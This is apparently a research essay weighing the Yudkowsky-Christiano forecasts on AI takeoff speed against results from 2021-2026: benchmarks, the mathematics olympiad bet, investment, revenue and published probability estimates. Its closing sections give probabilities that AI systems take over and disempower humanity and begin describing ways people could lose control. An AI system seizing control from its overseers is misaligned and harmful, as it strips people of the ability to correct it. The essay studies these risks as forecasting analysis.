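Each man also described what would make him suspect that the other was right. Yudkowsky would see spending of more than $50 billion on a single AGI project as a weak sign, and he thought spending of $10 trillion might be twenty times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano would worry if AI grew slowly as a business, if it looked very clever but added little value, or if performance broke sharply away from its usual relation to model size. Cotra suggested two more signs in Yudkowsky's favour: a sharp upward break on benchmarks (standard tests of AI), and a small model that could learn an unfamiliar video game after a couple of hours of play.

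Yudkowsky then asked Christiano what should not happen before world output has doubled within a four-year period. Christiano named factories that build other factories in under two years, automated researchers that can do the machine learning experiments of 2020 without human input, and an AI that passes a competently run Turing test but has little economic value. He allowed that these could appear at the start of the four-year doubling.

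### Where they declined to predict

Yudkowsky more often declined to make predictions. He told Christiano and colleagues that he did not know much about the period before the end, and that for most questions he would extend the same trend lines as any good forecaster. This frustrated Christiano, because Yudkowsky also said events kept surprising people who reasoned as Christiano did. Christiano offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose, including benchmark scores, wages and the size of industries.

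Cotra proposed betting on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Yudkowsky would not bet on a single named test, because he could not have said in 2015 that Go would be the game to break its trend. He wanted a bet covering many trends, with a small stake and a large payout if trends broke upwards, but they never agreed on how to count the breaks.

In June 2022 Google's Minerva model solved about half of the problems in MATH, the test they had passed over. The summer before, a panel of forecasters had expected a score of about 13 per cent by then. Yudkowsky would have done well against those forecasters, but it is less clear that he would have beaten Christiano, who also expected to predict machine learning progress better than they did.

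Christiano and Yudkowsky sometimes failed to find a prediction they disagreed on. In their November 2021 conversation, Christiano's median forecast was that machine translation in 2024 would roughly match the quality of a good bilingual speaker typing as fast as possible. He thought it would earn very little. Yudkowsky expected much the same. When Yudkowsky asked whether a small company with a far better translator would surprise him, Christiano said he would first have to learn how much Google spent on translation and earned from it.

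The same conversation includes the only case in which Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to check their views against a result. Yudkowsky had read about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. That suggested a gain in data efficiency of up to 2,000 times, and Yudkowsky said that, if true, it seemed to falsify Christiano's view for modern AI. But MuZero had reached higher scores with its extra training, and an outside estimate put the real gain at about four times. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain was ordinary. DeepMind also published a similar result at about the same time, so no other group had gained a large lead over it.

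Yudkowsky conceded a "Bayes point" to Christiano, which is credit for giving a higher probability to what happened. He added that if progress were jerky, Christiano would win a little in most weeks and lose more once every year or two. He is right, and this makes the dispute hard to score. A fair score requires choosing a long list of events in advance and counting the dull results as carefully as the exciting ones.

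### The mathematics olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's best school mathematicians work on six problems over two days. Christiano put the chance that an AI could win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at no more than 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more.

They staked credibility instead of money. Suppose an observer gives both men equal weight, then multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to what happened. A gold medal would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's (16/8), a gain of one bit. Without a gold medal, Christiano's relative weight would grow by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1, a gain of roughly an eighth of a bit. Christiano therefore stood to gain a little with high probability and lose more with low probability. Yudkowsky had said much the same about jerky progress in general.

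In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had claimed only that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025, so he was right even though the models were unreleased. Some readers doubted that unreleased models met the exact terms. The result is one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, which doubles the odds in his favour. If the olympiad is the only evidence, an observer who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 should now favour him by 2 to 1. Christiano later said that smaller updates would be reasonable, because neither man had thought carefully about the question.

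Christiano had also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4 per cent. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics (problems about counting and arranging) and problem 6 was algebra. In either of those two cases, it would be problem 3.

In 2024, DeepMind's systems solved four problems, including number 6, which only five contestants solved. But number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, so number 3 counted as the hardest under the rule, and the systems failed to solve it. They had also taken up to three days on some problems, far longer than contestants get. In 2025, number 6 was combinatorics and number 3 was number theory, so number 6 counted as the hardest, and neither company's model solved it. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem therefore held, though in 2024 this was partly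 because of how the rule was worded.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medal was much less informative than it sounds, because the 2025 problems were unusually uneven in difficulty, as rated by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team.

| 2025 problem | Field | Difficulty | Solved by the AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
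| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

Solving the five easier problems could not show a new ability, because AI had already solved harder ones. Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's American olympiad, and AlphaProof, one of DeepMind's 2024 systems, had solved one rated 40. The sixth problem was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI still saw a gain in reliability, since each model had one attempt at each problem and left no logical gaps.

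This is a good argument about how much AI improved shortly before July 2025, but it doesn't support Christiano's forecast. He made the forecast in 2021, so the earlier successes that Epoch lists are further evidence that AI was improving faster than he expected. They also suggest that AI improved in moderate steps, as he expected.

The olympiad result favours Yudkowsky on timing but is very weak evidence about sudden jumps. Somebody who believed in perfectly smooth progress could have given a gold medal a 50 per cent chance by assuming a steeper trend. Christiano was uneasy about the bet for a related reason. He thought most deep learning researchers would side with Yudkowsky, so a win for Yudkowsky would not support anything distinctive in Yudkowsky's view of takeoff.

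A gold medal is also a noisy measure. An experienced olympiad juror pointed out in reply to Christiano that a collection of specialised programs might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper, enough for gold, without coming close to solving its hardest problem. With four contests to choose from, at least one paper was fairly likely to suit such programs.

### Broad measures of ability

Measures that combine many tests are less sensitive to luck of this kind. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale. The figures below come from two Epoch AI pages, the undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The last column is calculated from those figures.

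| System | Released | Index | Points gained per year since the system above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch AI fitted its own trend to the best score at each date and found that progress sped up once, by about 90 per cent after April 2024, and has since held fairly steady at 14 or 15 points a year. By the earlier conversion, in which doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points, 15 points a year is equivalent to making software ten times as efficient every year, although some of the gain comes from extra compute.

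METR's time horizon followed a similar pattern until early 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which is almost six doublings in 29 months, or about one every five months. METR's doubling time was 196 days over the whole series from 2019, but 89 days for the period since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, which requires success in 80 per cent of attempts instead of half.

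The series then reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The series therefore can't show whether progress has jumped since the spring of 2026.

Both measures favour Christiano on the shape of progress. They support him less on its pace, because he often reasoned with quantities that double or halve about once a year. They are also only mild evidence against Yudkowsky, who told Christiano and the other participants that his side should expect smooth progress almost all the time. A combined index is smooth partly because it averages many tests, so a jump in one ability may hardly move it.

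The way companies built these systems also fits Christiano's forecast slightly better. Today's language models still use the transformer, but with much more compute and training that rewards correct results as well as good text prediction. That is close to the larger models and altered training objective he described. Yudkowsky could reply that learning to reason was the big change he had in mind. He had also warned that this forecast would be hard to judge because developers would add any useful innovation to the next model.

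Christiano told Yudkowsky in November 2021 that his view would be seriously challenged if a clever insight in an uncrowded area led to a big application. The leading systems have instead come from some of the most heavily funded companies in the field. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026). This favours Christiano, although Yudkowsky had also come to think that heavy spending would probably continue to matter if AGI arrived soon.

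### Steep scores on single tests

Individual benchmarks can look completely different. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI into small game-like environments whose rules it must work out. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent, according to a revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on July 24, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on September 3.

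These scores are comparable because they do not depend on special software from the model's maker. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. The difference between Astra's two scores shows how much the software around a model can matter, but it does not measure progress over time.

A rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months looks like a jump. It could also come from an ability that improves at a constant rate, as converting the scores into odds makes clear. A score of 0.5 per cent means odds of success of 1 to 199. If the odds triple every month, the score over the next six months is:

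| Months after release | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% | 12% | 29% | 55% | 79% |

The score barely moves for two months and then rises steeply, although the odds improve at the same rate every month. The real scores, 30 per cent after about four months and 63 per cent after a little more than five, fit this curve surprisingly well. The fit proves little, because it rests on three results from two companies and treats the score as a simple success rate. But it does show that a score can rise steeply without a sudden change in the underlying ability.

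The steepness also depends on how much a test's problems vary in difficulty. A steadily improving AI's score climbs gradually if the problems range from very easy to very hard, but if they are all about equally hard, the AI goes quickly from solving nearly none of them to solving nearly all. Christiano anticipated this in his discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, saying that results on hard problems stay flat for a while before rising, so forecasters should look at problems of many difficulties.

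Yudkowsky answered in the same discussion that if the world ended the way he predicted, somebody could still draw a curve through past events and declare that everything had been on trend. The odds calculation above is open to this complaint, because a score of 0.5 per cent in March 2026 gave nobody good grounds for predicting 63 per cent by September.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore favours Yudkowsky somewhat. Scores on it broke sharply upward, and learning unfamiliar games is close to the ability Cotra named, though she had small models in mind and Astra is its maker's flagship. How much this matters for takeoff depends on whether dangerous abilities improve like the index or like the single test. An AI that fails at the last step of breaking into a well-defended computer network has achieved nothing, so the success rate for such attacks could also stay near zero for a long time and then rise within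 months.

Mathematics is another test of how fast AI crosses the human range. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the Chinese outlet QbitAI describes progress on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent about fourteen months later. The comparison is rough because Epoch corrected many faulty problems in between.

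Computers took decades to get from strong amateur to world champion in chess and Go. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would make this kind of progress in less and less time, which looks right, at least on tests. Christiano also expected it to take years instead of decades, so he was wrong about these benchmarks by less than the word "slow" suggests. Progress on real work looks more gradual. Programming assistants were useful but unreliable for several years, as Christiano predicted, before Anthropic reported that AI wrote most of its code.

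### Investment and revenue

Christiano's forecasts about money have been the most accurate. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, Fortune, July 2026), and Alphabet raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion (*Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, SiliconANGLE, July 2026).

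These sums include buildings and ordinary cloud computing, and most of the AI chips will serve customers, so they are not what Christiano meant by hundreds of billions of dollars at Google for automating AI research. They are still far closer to his picture than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said that $50 billion should make an observer begin to suspect that Christiano was right, and each of the larger budgets is several times that. But he was thinking of a single project and called this weak evidence.

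But the industry is still small compared with what Christiano expected before takeoff. He told Cotra and Yudkowsky that making and researching computer hardware and software would probably account for 10 to 20 per cent of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement. The four companies' planned spending is about 0.7 per cent of world output. If AI took over its own research within the next year or two, that would happen long before the industry reached the size Christiano expected.

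The leading AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the yearly doubling that Christiano guessed for OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's total revenue rose from $6 billion a year in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's was more than $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Company-wide revenue is not a fair test of a forecast about one product, but yearly doubling now looks far too slow as a forecast for the industry.

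Yudkowsky had proposed that he should win if income from Codex looked "jumpier" than a smooth exponential. Something like that happened at Anthropic. *'It surprised us'* (May 2026), on the French site Clubic, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for ten. At that rate they tripled in three months, while the plan implied a little less than a doubling. This supports Yudkowsky on jumpiness, and he had picked programming tools as a likely place for it because governments hardly regulate them. The size of the revenue supports Christiano, who expected AI to become a very large business before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

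Christiano did worse on chips. He told Yudkowsky that Nvidia could not keep charging what he estimated was ten times the cost of its processors, and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) reports that sales rose 106 per cent in a year. Sales figures don't show the markup or whether the shares lagged, but they make it unlikely that Nvidia was losing its lead. Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own, so he gets no credit for the outcome. But he had remarked that such a large and lasting lead did not sound like Christiano's competitive world, and in that respect the episode counts slightly against the crowded-field argument.

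### Adoption and world output

Ordinary businesses have moved much more slowly than investors. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

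Programming shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Christiano said that AI which looked very smart without adding much value would be a sign that we are in the world Yudkowsky predicted. These results partly fit that description. But customers are paying AI companies well over $100 billion a year, if the reports are right, and presumably get some value in return. Adoption is also rising in both surveys. The evidence favours Yudkowsky's view of the obstacles to using AI, but it doesn't show that they will hold growth down for as long as he expects.

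World output is growing at about 3 per cent a year, while doubling in four years would require growing 19 per cent a year. So far this favours neither man, because even Christiano expects growth to speed up only once AI does much more of the world's work. Their disagreement will become clearer with each year in which AI becomes much more capable and output growth does not speed up.

That disagreement may come sooner because of the automated researcher on Christiano's list. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Christiano described an AI that could do the experiments of 2020, which is easier than open-ended research, so AI may already be close to that. If it is, his forecast can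 be right only if the four-year doubling starts soon.

Even if world growth rose to 19 per cent a year as early as October 2026, output would not finish doubling until October 2030. If a one-year doubling began before then, the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test, however smoothly AI had improved.

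## Estimates of how likely a fast takeoff is

Christiano, the leading critic of fast takeoff, has always treated it as a real possibility. In a comment in early 2022, he gave about a 30 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, meaning that world output will double in a single year without first doubling over a complete four-year period. He gave perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines. People who cite him as having shown that a fast takeoff won't happen are therefore claiming more than he does.

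The other 70 per cent included more than slow takeoff. Christiano listed three more outcomes that he considered about as likely as Yudkowsky's: no singularity at all, rapid economic growth with only moderate automation of thinking, and a single dominant power that halts growth before output can double in four years. The last would fail his test for a slow takeoff, and the first probably would too. At 10 to 20 per cent each, these two would account for 20 to 40 of the 70 percentage points.

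### Christiano's later estimate

Christiano has since raised his estimate of a fast takeoff, by the same test, to 40 to 50 per cent. He gave this figure in the online discussion where he calculated what happens if AI output triples every year. He thought the output of general AI systems was already more than tripling each year, and AI that simply replaces people fails the test when output grows about threefold a year. But he put nearly all of the 40 to 50 per cent on cases that only just count as fast. His probability for the kind of sudden leap that Yudkowsky's side describes had fallen below 10 per cent, depending on the definition.

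His two estimates moved in opposite directions because the test has a sharp boundary. Suppose output grows by 90 per cent over four years and then doubles in one. This counts as a fast takeoff, even though growth averaged 17 per cent a year beforehand, which no government could have missed. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, by contrast, growth stays near 5 per cent a year until the end. Christiano's higher figure is therefore not much of a concession to Yudkowsky.

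He still saw perhaps a 30 per cent chance that a division of labour, with AI doing the short tasks and people the long ones, would be enough to make the takeoff clearly slow. He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI earns before it transforms the world. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the result depends heavily on how one values investors' bets on future AI. AI companies' revenue is still in that lower range today.

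His estimate also depends on when AGI arrives. One participant in these discussions recalled him saying that if AGI came within ten years, the takeoff would probably be fast, and invited Christiano to correct the recollection. That follows from the test, because a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling to finish first, and none has begun. Christiano considered the 2030s the most likely decade for transformative AI. His 30 per cent estimate, and even his 50 per cent one, would therefore be too low for someone who expects it before 2030.

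### Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo

Yudkowsky rarely states a probability, but he did endorse a reconstruction of his view by Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI. Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky would consider a slow takeoff, by Christiano's test, far less than 30 per cent likely because so many things have to go right:

- AI able to double the economy has to be possible before the world ends.
- That AI must not lead to superintelligence within four years.
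- Superintelligence must not arrive within those four years by some other route.
- Researchers have to choose to build the economically useful AI first.
- Businesses have to find a wide variety of large uses for it.
- Regulators have to let them.

If each of these six conditions had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all six being true would be 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 53 per cent. Multiplying in this way probably makes a slow takeoff look too unlikely, because the conditions tend to be true together. For example, if AI is useful long before it is dangerous, researchers have more reason to build it and businesses have more time to adopt it.

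The list also doesn't show that a fast takeoff is likely by the same test, because a fast takeoff, too, requires output to double in a year. In the scenario Yudkowsky described when he and Christiano debated the essay, output might never double that quickly. After reading Bensinger's list, another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky would give 5 per cent to a soft takeoff, 80 per cent to a hard one and 15 per cent to something else. Yudkowsky didn't give these figures himself, though they are sometimes the only ones available for him.

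Kokotajlo put the probability of a fast takeoff at 70 per cent in the intuitive sense of the term, and at about 85 per cent by Christiano's test. The 15-point difference comes only from the definition and is half the size of Christiano's original estimate, so a reader who compares forecasts without checking their definitions could easily mistake a difference in wording for a disagreement.

AI Impacts never gave a number for its conclusion about jumps around AGI. The conclusion is more relevant to the classic scenario than to Christiano's test, because AI Impacts thought that one party would arguably need a large jump to gain a decisive advantage.

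### Davidson's distribution

Davidson gave a full range of probabilities in 2023, when he published his takeoff model. He measured the time from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. If AGI arrives by 2100, he thought this would take:

- less than three months with a probability of about 10 per cent;
- less than one year with about 25 per cent;
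- less than three years with about 50 per cent;
- less than ten years with about 80 per cent.

He warned that his probabilities were still changing a lot, and that the first was especially shaky.

The interval depends on how far apart the two systems are and how fast AI is improving when the weaker one appears. Davidson measured both in *effective compute*, or compute adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much as the 20 per cent system. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year by then, and possibly a hundredfold. Covering the gap would take nearly six years at fivefold growth and two years at a hundredfold. A three-year takeoff would require growth of about 22-fold a year.

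The gap could be much smaller. Making a neural network three times larger, roughly the difference between chimpanzee and human brains, takes about ten times as much compute. If chimpanzees could not do even 20 per cent of human work, a tenfold increase might be enough to cross the gap, which would take about nine months at 22-fold growth a year. But AI has large advantages at some tasks, such as those that depend on memorising, and might reach 20 per cent by methods that don't work for the rest. Machines have taken over most of the work that people did in 1700 without coming close to general intelligence. Davidson gave about 40 per cent to a takeoff of more than five years, largely for this reason.

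His distribution also depends on how hard AGI is to build. He assumed that training it with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 arithmetic operations. With 10^31 instead, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year rose from 25 to 40 per cent, and the chance of one lasting less than three years rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than his model expected, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Faster progress shortens the time needed to cross a given gap, so the takeoff times he estimated in 2023 may now be somewhat too long.

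Davidson also estimated how long AI would take to go from automating 20 per cent of AI research to automating all of it. He gave a probability of about 10 per cent to less than one year, 30 per cent to less than three years and 70 per cent to less than ten. Takeoff looks slower by this measure than when it is measured from 20 per cent of tasks in the whole economy, because he expects AI to automate its own research earlier than other work. By the time AI could do 20 per cent of tasks in the economy, it would already be doing a larger share of AI research and speeding up its own progress.

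All these figures measure what AI could do rather than how much it is used. Davidson thought that if AI is safe, it might take about ten years to go from doing 20 per cent of economic tasks in practice to more than 95 per cent, because of ordinary delays, resistance from workers and justified caution. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives one argument for a shorter delay, that AGI could install itself, connect to a company's systems and train the staff. He considers regulation a very strong argument for a longer one. AI that became able to do everything within three years could therefore still transform the economy slowly enough to pass Christiano's test.

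Davidson also thought there was about a 15 per cent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. That amount corresponds to about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, so the world would not have changed much by then. His estimate falls within the range that Christiano gave in 2022 for the probability of Yudkowsky's world, although the two men defined the event differently.

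### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, measures takeoff from a later starting point than Davidson does. Its first milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Its last is superintelligence, which the group defines as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

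In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would go from one to the other in less than a year and a 60 per cent chance that it would take less than three. With his inputs, the group's model gave 26 and 43 per cent. He used his own judgment to raise the second figure by 17 points, mainly because the model doesn't account for AI helping to design and make chips and to automate the rest of the economy.

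Takeoff speed in the model depends mostly on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If taste doesn't improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, the intelligence explosion can fizzle out, and AI then needs more chips to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo called the model the best available, but he didn't trust it very much on arrival dates and trusted it even less on takeoff speed.

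The group's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), depicts AI going from superhuman coding to superintelligence within months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) estimates that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario has therefore been fairly accurate about the period before takeoff, but its takeoff forecast is untested because nobody has built an automated coder yet.

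The same update included training time in the model, which Ord says the usual equations ignore. This made the model's takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, then adjusted the results by hand. He thought the model left out steps that have to happen in sequence, so in a quarter of the simulations he did not allow a takeoff shorter than six months. He also thought it left out faster chip production, so he capped the length of takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. Before his other adjustments, the first change removes a quarter of the probability of a takeoff under six months, and the second halves the probability of one over five years. He measured takeoff up to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence.

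All the forecasts in the 2026 update assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. The group had previously been unclear about this, and some members had ignored the possibility that governments would slow it down. Laws, pauses and caution would lengthen the real interval, so these forecasts are better read as estimates of what could happen if nobody intervened.

### What forecasting platforms show

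Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts for accuracy, has a question on Christiano's exact test, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). By April 2025, its 221 forecasters gave a 57 per cent probability, with a range from 40 to 65, that world output would double over four years before it doubled in one. Their probability of a fast takeoff is at most the remaining 43 per cent, which also covers the possibility that output never doubles in a year.

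Metaculus forecasters have also estimated how long superintelligence will take to arrive after "weak AGI", a less demanding standard than AGI. In July 2025, the median answer to *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) was 30 months, with a lower quartile of 8 months and an upper quartile of ten years. Forecasters gave a probability of only 1.2 per cent to an interval of less than about a day, and ten times that to one of more than 50 years. The median had hardly changed in 2026, at 28 months, after a year of rapid AI progress.

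The site's forecasts are not very consistent with each other. Thirty-five forecasters gave a median of 7.4 per cent for annual world growth five years after AGI. At that rate, output takes almost ten years to double. Even the top of their range, 11.6 per cent, is far below the 19 per cent needed for output to double in four years. Different people answer each question, so the forecasts don't represent a single view of takeoff. Forecasters also have little reason to put much probability on Yudkowsky's scenario, because they would receive no points if AI killed everyone.

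Expert surveys are also sensitive to wording. The AI Futures Project notes that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability. If experts' answers about when AGI will arrive depend this much on wording, their answers about the few years afterwards are probably at least as sensitive to it.

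### Which estimates can be compared

| Event | Condition | Date | Forecaster | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output doubles in one year with no earlier four-year doubling | None | Early 2022 | Christiano | About 30% |
| Same event | None | Later, undated | Christiano | 40–50% |
| Same event | None | Undated | Kokotajlo | About 85% |
| A four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling | None | April 2025 | Metaculus | 57% |
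| A world like the one Yudkowsky imagines | None | Early 2022 | Christiano | 10–20% |
| A sudden leap of that kind | None | Later, undated | Christiano | Under 10% |
| Hard takeoff, loosely defined | None | Undated | A commenter, guessing Yudkowsky's view | 80% |
| AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under 3 months / 1 year / 3 years / 10 years | AGI by 2100 | 2023 | Davidson | 10% / 25% / 50% / 80% |
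| AI goes from 20% to 100% of AI research in under 1 / 3 / 10 years | AGI by 2100 | 2023 | Davidson | 10% / 30% / 70% |
| AI adds under $3 trillion a year when it first becomes able to disempower humanity | None | 2023 | Davidson | 15% |
| Automated coder to superintelligence in under 1 / 3 years | An automated coder exists | December 2025 | Lifland | 30% / 60% |
| Weak AGI to superintelligence in under 8 / 28 months | Weak AGI exists | 2026 | Metaculus | 25% / 50% |

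Only the first four rows use the same test, and they show a real disagreement. Their probabilities of a fast takeoff range from 30 to 85 per cent, with the Metaculus forecasters at 43 per cent or less. Part of the disagreement may be about when AGI will arrive, because an earlier arrival leaves less time for a four-year doubling beforehand.

Lifland's forecast and Davidson's forecast for AI research are roughly comparable, although Lifland's interval starts and ends later. Lifland gives takeoffs under three years twice the probability that Davidson does. Converting any of the forecasts of an interval into a probability for Christiano's test requires further assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI.

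Davidson's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. Someone who accepts this estimate and gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving by then should put the overall probability of such a takeoff this century at 20 per cent.

### How far an argument moves the odds

How much an argument changes a reader's probability estimate depends on their initial estimate. Christiano once suggested an update based on AI revenue, when he expected general AI systems to earn around $1 billion in 2023. This update illustrates the point, but its inputs are rough and the result is not an estimate of the real probability.

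Suppose that in a slow takeoff, AI revenue is certain to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes. Suppose that in a fast takeoff, growth explodes when revenue is somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Revenue of $100 billion a year is past four of those steps. In a fast takeoff, revenue had only a one-in-three chance of getting that far, so reaching it cuts the odds of a fast takeoff by a factor of 3.

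Readers who accept this argument should divide their odds of a fast takeoff by three, but they can still disagree about whether one is likely. A reader who started at 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) should now be at 75 per cent (3 to 1), one who started at 50 per cent should be at 25 per cent, and one who started at 15 per cent should be at about 6 per cent. A reader who started at 99 per cent should still be at 97 per cent.

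Byrnes rejected the update when Christiano proposed it. He doesn't regard language models as early versions of AGI, so he thought his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about their revenue. Christiano replied that anyone who forecasts a fast takeoff is also forecasting that weaker AI systems won't transform the world first, so at some point the growing impact of those systems has to count as evidence against a fast takeoff.

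Christiano is right about that, but Byrnes had a good objection to the lower end of the range. Translation alone was a $60 billion industry, and computers had been doing some of it since the 1990s, so hardly anyone should have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion. If the range starts at $1 billion instead of $10 million, revenue of $100 billion has passed two of the four tenfold steps, and the odds halve. The reader who started at 90 per cent would then end at 82 per cent.

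Christiano also accepted that a believer in fast takeoff might expect revenue to stop only between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. For that person, nothing so far is evidence against a fast takeoff, and the whole update would come as revenue grew through that range.

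## Catastrophe after a gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano warned that even in a slow takeoff "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance". He expected a slow takeoff to give researchers time to try out safety methods and governments time to react, but that time might be only a few years, with everything else changing too.

His estimates of the danger are high for someone often cited as the reassuring side of the debate. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk, fairly narrowly defined, at about 10 per cent, and higher if AI came soon. In 2023 he published a fuller set of guesses, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* lists.

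| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that people built takes over | 15% |
| AI that people built doesn't take over, but smarter AI that it builds later does | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| People permanently damage their future in some other way, such as a lasting dystopia | 15% |
| Any of these | 46% |

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. He gave a lower figure, 11 per cent, for a takeover in which most people die, because AI that had taken over might still care about people a little. He asked readers to treat all these numbers as having half a significant figure.

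The estimates assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, Christiano would raise the first figure from 15 per cent to about 50. He therefore expects people's efforts to remove more than two-thirds of that risk, so it matters how much time they have and whether they use it.

### Two ways to lose control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano wrote that he expected people to lose control when AI was already in wide use. He doubted the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He thought people could lose control in two ways.

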